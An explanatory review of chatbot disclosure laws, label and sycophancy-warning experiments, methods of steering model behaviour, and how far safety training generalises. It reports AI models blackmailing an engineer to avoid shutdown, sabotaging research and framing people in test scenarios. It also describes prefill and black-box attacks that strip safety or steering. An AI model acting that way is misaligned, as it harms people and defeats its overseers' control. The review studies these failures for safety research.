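A label can inform people without protecting them, and legislators often want it to do both. When New York passed the first US law on companion chatbots in 2025, State Senator Kristen Gonzalez said it would protect vulnerable users from the risks of relying on digital companions over real people, according to Pluribus News' *N.Y. enacts companion chatbot guardrails*.

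### What a label can tell the user

The word "label" covers several kinds of notice. A content label marks a text or image as made by AI. A notice in a chat window tells users that the chatbot is not human. A warning describes a known fault, such as a tendency to agree with the user.

Of these, the warning gives users the clearest reason to trust a particular answer less. Suppose half the proofs that users submit are sound, and a user believes the chatbot answers "Yes" to 91% of sound proofs and 10% of flawed ones. After a "Yes", this user should be 90% confident that the proof is sound, because 0.91/(0.91 + 0.10) is 0.90. But the sycophantic model in the earlier example answers "Yes" to 91% of sound proofs and 67% of flawed ones, so a user who knew this should be only 58% confident.

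A notice that the chatbot is AI includes neither of these figures. Even a perfect warning would leave the user at 58% for every proof that gets a "Yes", so they would still have to look for the mistake.

### What the law requires

By September 2026, twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots, and all twelve require providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI system, as Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) report in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are already in effect, and the other nine follow in 2027. Washington's law will also require providers to stop chatbots from expressly claiming to be human to any user.

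The table shows the main disclosure duties in New York, California and the European Union.

| Law | Applies from | What people must be told |
|---|---|---|
| New York's first companion law | 2025 | Recurring reminders that they are not communicating with a human |
| California's SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | That the chatbot is AI, if a reasonable person would be misled; known minors also get reminders at least every three hours |
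| EU AI Act, transparency duties | 2 August 2026, in the Act's original timetable | That certain media are AI-generated, and that a chatbot is AI unless this is obvious |
| California's Adam's Law (SB 1119) | 1 July 2027 for most duties | Periodic notices to children, in language suited to them |

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), the reminder that minors receive every three hours also tells them to take a break. Operators must warn all users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors, and anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. According to an official analysis for the California Assembly, an earlier draft would have required a notice at the start of every conversation and every three hours after that, and not only for minors. Technology trade groups opposed that draft.

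California has since replaced the rules for minors. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that the new act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its obligations begin on 1 July. The text of the act, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), deletes the old notices for minors and sets no later date for the deletion. For those six months, California children therefore seem to have only the notices that apply to everyone.

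Bills to require labels on AI-made content have had less success in the US Congress. Members introduced an AI Labeling Act and an AI Disclosure Act in 2023, but neither passed.

### Labels on arguments and images

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 experiment that tested whether labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less convincing. The researchers asked 1,601 Americans how strongly they supported one of four policies, such as paying college athletes, on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants then read a message about the policy that GPT-4o had written and the researchers had corrected for factual errors. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about its author.

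The messages shifted participants' views by 9.74 points on average. People noticed the labels, and 92.0% of those who saw one believed it. But the shift was only 0.11 points larger with the AI label than with no label, and 1.04 points smaller than with the human label. Neither difference was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the first comparison runs from −1.73 to 1.96, so the AI label could have reduced the shift, but probably by less than a fifth. The labels also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. However, older participants reacted more negatively to the AI label than to the human one.

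This result doesn't necessarily show poor judgement, because the messages relied on evidence, and a sound argument is equally sound whoever wrote it. The word "expert" may also have offset some people's distrust of AI. However, the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (2026) describes research by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label did make health messages less persuasive, although strong arguments partly made up for it.

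Labels had clearer effects on images. Wittenberg and colleagues showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with AI-made images that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. In the first of two experiments, an "AI-Generated" label reduced belief in a post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary). A "Manipulated" label reduced it by 0.27 and a "False" label by 0.23. In the second experiment, a label that described the image as both AI-generated and potentially misleading had the largest effect, reducing belief by 0.34.

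An image may persuade people because it looks like evidence that something happened. Learning that AI made it makes it much weaker evidence, whereas the strength of an argument, such as one for paying athletes, doesn't depend on who wrote it. Even so, in experiments, labels that mentioned only AI had little effect on whether people said they would share or like a post. Every image was misleading, so the results don't show whether the same labels would make people doubt honest uses of AI.

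### When labels reduce trust in true information

Teng Lin and Yiqing Zhang, in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, compared true and false content. They had GPT-4 write eight posts about food safety and disease prevention in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social network. Four were accurate and four repeated known rumours. Each post was randomly assigned to appear with or without a red notice that software had detected it as AI-generated. A sample of 433 people in China rated the posts' credibility from 1 to 5.

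The label lowered the credibility of true posts by about 0.2 points and raised that of false ones. More careful reading should have lowered the ratings of false posts and left those of true posts unchanged, so the result suggests that the label did not make people read more carefully. The researchers suggest that people regard machines as objective, which makes false claims that sound factual more believable, but also as poor at explaining things, which makes true claims less believable.

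A simpler possible explanation is that the label merely made people less sure of their own judgement. In a pretest, the researchers had chosen true posts that people rated above 3.5 and false posts rated between 1.5 and 2.5, so less certainty would pull both ratings towards the middle and produce the same pattern. The study used only eight posts, with no usernames or likes to help readers judge them, so it is weak evidence that AI labels generally make misinformation more credible. It gives better support to the narrower claim that a label can make accurate information less credible.

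Public health agencies would face that drawback if they used AI to write their messages. In December 2024, Long, Oyewole and colleagues showed 1,500 US adults four posts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, for *The Disclosure Dilemma*. The posts were real and, as far as the researchers knew, involved no AI, so any difference came from the label. Disclosing AI use at the start lowered the posts' credibility by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. Labelling them "edited" by AI was no better than "generated" by AI.

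Participants who saw a disclosure also learned slightly less. Long and colleagues report a 17% drop in the information retained, but in their statistical model the 17% is a drop in the odds of a correct answer. Participants averaged 6.32 correct answers out of 8, or 79%. Reducing the odds by 17% from that level gives about 76%, a loss of roughly a quarter of one question.

Hiding AI use was riskier for the agency than disclosing it. One group learned only afterwards that, according to news reports, the CDC had used AI for such posts and decided not to disclose it. They rated the agency's trustworthiness half a point lower than people who had known from the start. Part of that difference may have been a reaction to the decision to hide it, which the news reports made explicit. Early disclosure left trust in the CDC largely intact, so an organisation that expects people to find out about its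 AI use has a practical reason to disclose it early, even though this makes its messages a little less effective.

### Warning people about sycophancy

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, June 2026) reported the most direct test of a warning about a model's fault. Each of the 2,610 participants discussed a conflict from their own life with a chatbot over eight turns. The chatbot was GPT-4o with a system prompt that told it to regard the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable.

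The first group saw no banner. The second saw a plain notice that the chatbot was AI and not human. The third saw a warning that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The fourth saw the same warning with an added sentence about harm to people's relationships and well-being. Each banner stayed on screen throughout the conversation.

The table shows the difference between each group and the group with no banner, in standard deviations. A successful warning would lower people's trust and their sense of being right, and raise their willingness to make amends.

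| Banner | Moral trust in the chatbot | Sense of being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI notice | Less than 0.08 either way | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| Sycophancy warning | −0.18 | −0.08 | +0.06 |
| Warning with harms | −0.16 | −0.09 | −0.01 |

The plain notice had no detectable effect on any measure. Both warnings significantly lowered trust, made the chatbot seem less objective and made people less likely to want to use it again. These effects were small. With a difference of 0.18, a randomly chosen person who saw the warning would trust the chatbot more than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 45% of the time. None of the changes in the last two columns was statistically significant.

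Ibrahim and colleagues offer several explanations. A warning may affect what people think of the chatbot without changing how it makes them feel. Participants felt just as understood and cared for with the warnings as without them. People may also accept that flattery works on others but doubt that it works on them. Earlier research on flattery between people found that it can influence them even when they recognise it as insincere.

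The title somewhat overstates the evidence, though. Before the experiment, the researchers decided to count a warning as ineffective only if the confidence interval ruled out an improvement of 0.15 or more. For the sense of being right, the intervals allowed improvements of up to 0.19 with the sycophancy warning and 0.20 with the longer one, so that result is inconclusive by the study's own rule. The evidence that the longer warning is ineffective is stronger for making amends, where the interval allowed an improvement of at most 0.09.

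The experiment also had no group that talked to a less sycophantic chatbot. It therefore can't show how much of the flattery's influence the warnings removed, or how they compare with fixing the model. Much of the sycophancy came from the system prompt, so in this case a developer could have reduced it by changing a few sentences in the prompt. The researchers recommend improving the model's behaviour, for example by having it ask questions before it takes the user's side.

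### Reminders for lonely users

UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises an opinion paper in which Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, argue that such reminders could do harm. They cite studies showing that people in relationships with chatbots already know their companions aren't human and become attached anyway. Some people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them or gossip, and confiding tends to deepen attachment. A reminder meant to weaken the attachment could therefore strengthen it.

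A reminder that a chatbot isn't a person could also sadden people who get emotional support from it. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry that it could make an isolated user feel even more alone and, in the most extreme cases, contribute to suicidal thoughts. They think reminders are more likely to hurt people who turn to a chatbot because they feel lonely, and might do less harm in less emotional conversations. They call for research on when to send reminders and when to pause them.

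Their argument combines findings about attachment and loneliness but does not rest on a trial of reminders among lonely people. Ibrahim and colleagues found no detectable harm from a plain AI notice, but their participants had one short conversation about a conflict, which is a poor test of how the notice would affect someone who has talked to the same companion every night for months.

If the argument is right, the details of each law matter. For adults, SB 243 requires a notice only when a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, so it mostly targets people who don't know they are talking to an AI. New York's recurring reminders also reach users who already know. Adam's Law requires repeated notices for children but leaves operators some freedom over wording and timing, so they could adjust the notices as research improves.

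### Honesty and more specific warnings

Supporters of labels can reply that honesty matters whether or not it changes anyone's mind. By that standard, the AI label in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment worked well. Without a label, 31% of participants correctly thought that AI had written the message and 39% thought a human had. With the AI label, 94.6% correctly identified AI as the author. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025), a policy brief on the study, says that labels may improve transparency but also recommends other safeguards, such as media literacy education.

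Warnings can also change beliefs when they are specific. Wittenberg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labels on content that fact-checkers had found false generally reduced both belief in it and sharing, even among people inclined to dismiss the labels as biased. These labels give the reader a reason to doubt a specific claim, because a fact-checker has examined it. The sycophancy banner, by contrast, looked the same whether the chatbot's last reply was fair or flattering.

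A chatbot could show a warning only beside replies that seem sycophantic, such as a "Yes" when a user asks whether a flawed proof is correct. The developer would need a program that can recognise these replies, and could also use that program to choose a better reply. Targeted warnings may therefore be most useful to those who can't change the model's output, such as a social network labelling other people's posts.

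Legislators have begun to regulate chatbots' flattery of children directly. From July 2027, Adam's Law requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop companion chatbots from giving children "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second law on companion chatbots on 28 October 2026, which bans a dozen "unsafe" features for users under 18 from 1 January 2027. A summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild, written before the signing, lists flattery and sycophancy among these features, along with suggesting that the AI is human. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that violations could lead to damages or a shutdown of the chatbot. A label disclosing that a chatbot flatters people would not satisfy a ban on flattery, so companies that serve minors will have to change what their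 chatbots write.

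## Which methods change behaviour most, and what do they cost?

In tests on the same task, a good prompt usually changes a model's replies more than light fine-tuning or a steering vector does. This advantage depends on the model having already learned to follow instructions, and a user's text can often undo it.

### Prompts, fine-tuning and steering vectors on one task

The best-known common test is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). A model receives an everyday instruction and has to work an unrelated concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its reply. The researchers took 500 concepts from descriptions of features inside Google's Gemma 2 models. They tested the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions, which Google had already trained to follow instructions.

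A language model acts as the judge. It gives each reply 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for responding to the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A reply with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets an overall score of 1.5, slightly less than its ordinary average of 1.67. A zero on any measure makes the overall score zero, so a method gets no credit for a reply that describes the bridge but ignores the question.

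For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction for each concept. Most of the other methods learned from 144 short examples per concept, half of which contained the concept. Generating these examples cost less than a cent per concept. The table shows each method's average score on each model.

| Method | What it changes | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The text the model starts from | 0.71 | 1.07 |
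| LoReFT | Activations, through a small trained edit | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full supervised fine-tuning | All the weights | 0.68 | Not tested |
| LoRA | The weights, through a small trained addition | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | Activations, through a trained steering vector | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| DiffMean | Activations, through a difference of averages | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | Activations, through a ready-made direction | 0.16 | 0.17 |

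Prompting and LoReFT tied on the smaller model. Prompting scored about 50% higher on the larger model than on the smaller one, while the fine-tuning methods' scores changed little. Prompting seems to benefit most from a model's general ability to follow instructions, which comes from post-training. AxBench therefore compares prompting a fully post-trained model with fine-tuning it slightly further, on just 72 examples per concept. It provides little evidence on whether a prompt could replace a developer's whole post-training programme. AxBench also tests adding a concept, which is a different task from removing a habit such as sycophancy.

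The last row of the table may underrate sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without labelled examples, to break a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature then needs a label, and AxBench used automatic descriptions, which were often shallow. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, instead matched features in Gemma 2 9B to tags that people had given posts on the website Stack Exchange, such as "baseball". The relabelled features steered the model nearly as well as LoRA, though still less well than prompting. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches and screened out features that seemed unlikely to steer well, whereas AxBench fixed its concepts in advance. Some features therefore work well, but a developer may not find one for the behaviour it wants to change.

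### Broad traits and exact wording

Simple steering vectors do much better when the target is broad. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested targets at three levels of detail. For example, the broadest target might be to express autonomy, the next to do so by presenting decisions as self-made, and the narrowest to use the word "self-authored". A language model scored the replies from 0 to 4 on AxBench's three measures. The table shows the harmonic means for Gemma 2 9B, averaged over targets for personality, sentiment and language.

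| Method | Broad aim | Manner of expression | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompt | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Difference of averages | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| Trained vector (RePS) | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

Both vectors matched the prompt for broad aims, but the difference of averages had almost no effect on exact wording, where the prompt worked just as well as before. The pattern was the same on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, except that prompting did better than the vectors even for broad aims once the prompt included three examples. Sycophancy is a broad trait, so AxBench's low scores for simple vectors may understate how much they can change it.

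Better steering vectors can narrow the gap with prompting. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains an edit to imitate a successful prompt's effect on the activations, varying the edit's strength from token to token. This method compares favourably with prompting on AxBench, but prompting is still better on IFEval, which has more complex instructions that a single direction can't represent.

### A control channel built in pretraining

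In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a separate control channel into the model MANCELLE-3B from the start of pretraining, so that users' messages would not weaken a developer's instructions.

The method extends Korbak and colleagues' "good" and "bad" markers to hundreds of properties. The researchers split web documents into segments and used a sparse autoencoder from another model to detect the features in each one. They discarded most of the 65,536 features and grouped 7,208 into 844 units, each with a plain-language description. MANCELLE-3B's encoder reads a list of units that should be present in or absent from the next segment, and its decoder writes the text. The decoder can read the encoder's output at every layer, but the text cannot change that output.

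The researchers also swapped the continuations at 15% of the joins between segments. This often made the earlier text a poor guide to what came next, so the model had to rely more on the channel. When nobody sets the channel, the model predicts the next segment's units itself. To steer the model, a developer replaces some or all of those predictions with units that can come from example texts or from a one-sentence description of the concept.

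Probabilities show why a separate channel might help. Suppose an ordinary model has to infer from the conversation whether it is writing a candid review or a flattering one:

P("No") = P("No" if candid) × P(candid) + P("No" if flattering) × P(flattering)

Suppose the chance of "No" is 0.8 in a candid review and 0.1 in a flattering one. If the conversation makes the two kinds equally likely, the overall chance of "No" is 0.45. If the user then writes several messages seeking praise, and the probability of a candid review falls to 0.1, the chance of "No" falls to 0.17. A developer who sets the channel to "candid" fixes P(candid) at 1, which raises the chance of "No" to 0.8. The user's messages can then no longer make a candid review less likely, but they could still lower the chance of "No" within a candid review.

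Castillo and colleagues used AxBench concepts to compare MANCELLE-3B with Pythia 2.8B, a model of similar size and with a similar amount of pretraining, which they fine-tuned to hold conversations. They also tested Qwen2.5-3B and SmolLM3-3B, both trained on at least 20 times as much text. They fine-tuned two further versions of Pythia to follow a steering signal in the prompt.

An automated attacker then tried to remove each concept by adding text to the user's request. The attack was black-box, meaning the attacker could see only the model's replies. The table gives the concept score, from 0 to 2, before and after the attack.

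| Model and method | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| MANCELLE-3B, channel set from examples | 1.33 | 1.23 | 92% |
| MANCELLE-3B, channel set from a description | 1.16 | 1.02 | 88% |
| Pythia, ordinary prompt | 0.45 | 0.34 | 76% |
| Pythia, fine-tuned to follow the prompt | 1.66 | 1.41 | 85% |
| Pythia, fine-tuned to follow a list of attributes | 1.26 | 0.92 | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary prompt | 1.24 | 0.32 | 26% |
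| SmolLM3-3B, ordinary prompt | 1.22 | 0.24 | 19% |

Before the attack, the channel steered much more strongly than a prompt did on ordinary Pythia, and about as strongly as a prompt did on the better-trained models. Steering vectors on Pythia came close to the channel's effect only at strengths that ruined the text. But the version of Pythia fine-tuned to follow the prompt had a higher concept score than MANCELLE-3B before and after the attack, even though it lost a larger share of its score. The comparison somewhat favours the fine-tuned Pythia, because it received the concept in the same form in training and in the test, but ordinary fine-tuning still achieved much of what the new design was meant to provide.

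The channel's advantage was clearer against a stronger black-box attacker, a small language model trained separately against each concept. When the channel was set from examples, the attacker defeated it on 2 of the 37 concepts that the channel had successfully steered. The attacker defeated the prompt-following Pythia on 21 of 47 concepts and prompting on Qwen on 37 of 39. After this attack, MANCELLE-3B's average concept score was 1.33, compared with 1.14 for the fine-tuned Pythia.

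A language model judge gave these scores. When three people rated 150 replies, they matched the judge's concept score exactly 60% of the time, about as often as they matched one another. The judge was therefore no worse than a person, but small differences between methods deserve little weight.

### What the control channel costs

MANCELLE-3B scored 35.0% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, compared with 38.6% for the fine-tuned Pythia and 57.0% for Qwen. Castillo and colleagues attribute the small gap between MANCELLE-3B and Pythia to repeated data, since MANCELLE-3B was trained on the same 54 billion tokens nearly ten times.

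Repetition can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also compared a smaller version, with 412 million parameters, to an ordinary model of almost the same size trained on the same documents. The ordinary model solved 10.4% of a set of programming problems and scored 30.0% on MMLU, where guessing would give 25%. The version with the channel solved 1.2% of the problems and scored 20.8% on MMLU. Both models were weak, but the results suggest that the channel itself may reduce general ability.

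Labelling the training text also takes a lot of computation. It used 5% to 10% of the computing budget for MANCELLE-3B, and the share was that low only because the researchers labelled a small dataset and reused it. They estimate that labelling enough text to train in a single pass would take about half as much computation as pretraining.

The channel offers little protection against someone who can edit the model's internals. Subtracting a concept's direction from the activations weakened the channel about as much as it weakened the other methods. In another test, an attacker who could write directly into many of the layers reduced the effect to 28% of its original size. The protection is therefore useful mainly when the developer runs the model and users can only send it text.

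Describing the absence of a concept didn't work either, and moved the model towards the concept instead. Reversing the signal for the concept did work, so a developer who wanted less flattery would have to describe flattery and reverse its signal.

### Persuading people

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how what a model writes affects people, whereas AxBench and its successors measure only the writing. In three experiments, 76,977 participants in the UK talked with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no such conversation.

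Post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and prompting by as much as 27%. The best prompt, which told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence, shifted opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for "Be as persuasive as you can". Some prompts based on psychological theories, such as one that appealed to people's moral values, did worse than that basic prompt.

The 51% figure probably refers to Llama 3.1 8B, whose effect on people's opinions rose from about 6 points to 9 in Hackenburg and colleagues' earlier preprint. But this gain came from a form of best-of-n sampling, which left the model's weights unchanged. The researchers trained a separate reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, they generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted shift.

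When Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned on the 9,000 most persuasive conversations, persuasiveness rose by only 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant. Across the two Llama models they tested, choosing among replies added 2.32 points to an average of 7.3.

The study doesn't show that decoding works better than training in general, because it did not use the reward model for reinforcement learning. In Janiak and colleagues' tests of harmful requests, training with a reward model worked far better than using the same model to choose among 16 replies. OpenAI's own training also made a large difference. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, which the researchers believe was the same size. Outsiders can't tell which change in training was responsible.

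Choosing among replies helped much less with commercial models. It added 0.63 points to an average of 9.8, a small gain for generating at least 12 replies per turn. The researchers suggest that these models' replies vary less, which leaves the scorer less to choose from.

The gains often came with less accurate claims. The newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62% of the time with the prompt about facts and evidence, and 78% of the time with other prompts. Choosing persuasive replies lowered accuracy in the Llama models by 2.2 percentage points, while fine-tuning on persuasive conversations raised it by 4.9. The false claims may be a by-product of making more claims, since telling one model to invent information did not make it more persuasive.

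The UK's AI Security Institute, which led the study, cautions in *How do AI models persuade?* that it is unclear whether people would choose to have such long, fact-filled conversations outside an experiment.

### Comparing the costs

Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, compare prompting, fine-tuning and steering on eight criteria, including reliability, computation required and reversibility. They rate prompting as needing very little data and computation but sensitive to wording. Full fine-tuning is usually more reliable on the task it targets, but it needs more of both and can damage other abilities.

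Training a behaviour into a model is a one-off cost, so it makes most sense for heavily used behaviour that a company expects to keep. If the company could spend $20,000 to train in the behaviour from a 5,000-token system prompt, it would recover the money after 10 million calls at GPT-6.2 Astra's price for cached text, or 500,000 calls at the full price.

Ostermann and colleagues describe fine-tuning as hard to reverse. A developer that has kept the old weights can restore them quickly, but this also removes everything else the model learned in the same run. Removing a single trained behaviour takes more training. A developer can delete a prompt, scorer, rule or steering vector without changing the model itself.

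No common test covers all seven approaches. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs*, Azmat, Abbas and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers often judge each approach by measures suited to it. They propose measuring reply quality, speed, memory use and resistance to attack together. Some approaches would be difficult to fit into any such test. Researchers usually judge hard rules by whether the output has the right form, and labels by what users believe, and neither result converts into an AxBench score.

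The experiments described so far also don't directly compare post-training with a system prompt that uses the same specification, or a sycophancy warning with a less sycophantic chatbot.

The methods also differ in what they can guarantee. A hard rule can guarantee the form of a finished reply, and a label can ensure that a notice appears on the screen. For the other methods, developers have to rely on tests, which cover only some of the situations that users will create. The table compares all seven methods.

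| Approach | Access needed | One-off cost | Cost per query | Time to reverse | Kind of assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training with feedback after pretraining | Weights | Examples, labels or a scorer, then training and tests | None, unless the model learns to reason for longer | Minutes to restore old weights; a new run to remove one habit | Test results |
| Shaping behaviour during pretraining | The early training run | Filtering, labelling or writing documents, then pretraining or midtraining | None for changes to the data; a control channel adds an encoder | A new run from before the change | Test results, including attempts to retrain the model |
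| Scoring words or replies during decoding | Finished replies for best-of-n; often logits or activations for single tokens | A trained scorer | About n times the writing for best-of-n | Next request | Test results, limited by the scorer's accuracy |
| Hard rules on output | The decoding program, or an API that offers the rule | A schema or grammar | Usually a few per cent with fast tools | Next request | A guarantee of form, not meaning |
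| Editing internal activations | The running model's internals | Usually example texts, plus a search for the layer and strength | Very little | Next request | Test results at the chosen strength |
| Instructions in the prompt | Ordinary access | Minutes or hours of writing, plus tests | The prompt's tokens | Next request | Test results for the chosen wording |
| Disclosure labels and warnings | The product's interface | Wording and design | Almost none | The next update to the interface | That the notice appears, not that it changes what people do |

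## Does trained behaviour hold in situations training did not cover?

Training can change how a model behaves in situations unlike any in its training data, and this seems to work best when the data includes the reasons for the behaviour. But later training can weaken or reverse the effect, and models that do well in tests have still misbehaved on real websites.

### Safety training a few tokens deep

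In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi and colleagues found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. They compared pretrained and safety-trained versions of models, mainly Llama 2 and Gemma. After a harmful request, the two versions' token probabilities differ most at the start of the reply, where the safety-trained model has learned to begin a refusal, and are much more alike further in.

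Suppose a safety-trained model starts its reply to a harmful request with "Sorry" 99% of the time and "Sure" 1% of the time, and after "Sure" it gives the harmful answer 95% of the time. Ordinary users get the harmful answer in about 1% of cases. But some systems let users write the beginning of the model's reply. In a prefill attack, the attacker starts the reply with "Sure" and gets the harmful answer 95% of the time.

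Later fine-tuning can do similar damage even when the data is harmless, because it teaches the model to begin by doing what the user asked. If a model that starts its reply to a harmful request with "Sure" goes on to give a harmful answer 95% of the time, fine-tuning that raises the chance of starting with "Sure" from 1% to 40% raises the rate of harmful answers from about 1% to 38%. If the model instead went on to refuse nine times in ten after "Sure", the rate after the same fine-tuning would be only 4%.

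Qi and colleagues proposed a fine-tuning loss that limits how much the probabilities can change at the first few tokens. This could help a company that fine-tunes its own model, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can fine-tune with an ordinary loss instead.

Researchers have since tried to make safety training affect later tokens in the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a version that trains the model in stages. The researchers measured how strongly training suppressed each of the first 128 tokens in 200 unsafe replies. Across three models, the staged version produced about three times as much total suppression. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression was 9.0 with the staged version and 3.3 with standard DPO. The staged models also resisted prefill attacks better. However, the unsafe replies came from the same kind of data as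 the training examples, so the suppression could be weaker for unfamiliar requests.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the special markers that open the assistant's turn into the middle of replies and examined the model's activations there. These activations clearly separated harmful replies from harmless ones, far better than the activations at the last ordinary token, and the separation improved as the reply got longer. A model can therefore contain a clear signal that a reply is harmful and still continue writing it. A program that inserts the markers from time to time could use this signal to stop the reply.

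Reinforcement learning may also make good behaviour more durable. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, added a small amount of data to OpenAI's usual kind of training. The data were realistic conversations that tested traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for people's welfare. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks than a model trained with the same amount of computation. The 44 included tests of deception, sycophancy and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored).

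Some of the improvement carried over between subjects. Training on health conversations alone improved behaviour outside health, and training without any health or science conversations still improved answers about health. The model was also harder to prompt into harmful behaviour, although it followed helpful prompts as well as before.

Jagadeesh and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on bad medical advice. It gave somewhat better medical answers than a comparison model given the same fine-tuning, and it kept much more of its good behaviour on other subjects. But the comparison model in this test had received no reinforcement learning, so the durability may come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the beneficial traits.

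### Teaching a model the reasons

Anthropic's work on blackmail is a good test of whether training carries over to new situations, because Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, while the test scenarios had the model work as an agent with access to tools. In 2025 the company reported that models from several developers sometimes took harmful actions in these fictional scenarios, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

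*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the model had fallen back on what it learned from pretraining text, where AI systems in dramatic stories often behave badly. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that the effect of safety training depended partly on the name.

The researchers fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on several datasets and tested it in three scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table shows how often it took the harmful action, averaged over the three scenarios.

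| Extra training | Approximate size | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with replies that also give ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More scenarios with ethical reasons | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

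The first dataset had about 10,000 examples, and in every one the assistant turned down a temptation very similar to those in the test. Training on it removed only about a third of the harmful actions. The examples showed the model what to do, but the assistant often ignored the harmful option without discussing it.

To get replies that included reasons, the researchers added instructions to the system prompt while the model wrote the training examples. In one version, they told the model to be open about its uncertainty, oppose deception, and argue against unjust rules while leaving the final decision to people. They deleted these instructions before training, as in context distillation. The model showed the same good behaviour in the new replies as in the old ones but was more likely to discuss the ethics of the choice.

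The advice dataset was much less like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the assistant only discussed it. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether to let automated defences cut more of the network's capacity without human approval. The assistant discusses the risks of both choices and recommends involving the people responsible for the grid. Three million tokens of such conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios like the test.

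The model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on a broader automated audit. Training on scenarios close to a test can lower misbehaviour on that test without fixing the wider problem. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the test, and the model's blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. A developer who trains on a test also loses that test as a way to detect the problem.

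### The rewriting step

The advice dataset depended on how the conversations were written as well as on a good choice of topic. Claude wrote scenarios based on sections of Anthropic's constitution and then revised the users' messages. It drafted a reply with a system prompt that encouraged it to follow the constitution. Finally, it read the whole conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrote the reply to fit that section better.

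Kutasov and colleagues tested the effect of leaving out parts of this process. Without the revision of the users' messages, the rate of harmful actions was 2% instead of 1%, a difference within the margin of error. Without the final rewriting of the replies, it was 19%, almost as high as the 22% before any extra training. Almost all of the improvement therefore depended on the quality of the replies, so another company could train on similar conversations about dilemmas and see hardly any benefit.

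This also complicates the explanation that reasons matter more than actions. The unrewritten replies gave advice on ethical questions too, and Claude had written them with an encouraging system prompt. The rewritten replies were much better training data, but the experiment doesn't show which changes made them better.

### Documents, stories and later reinforcement learning

The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AI, before the usual fine-tuning on conversations. With a large, carefully made set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail. They showed the AI character's reasons and inner state as well as its actions. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of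 1.3 to 3.

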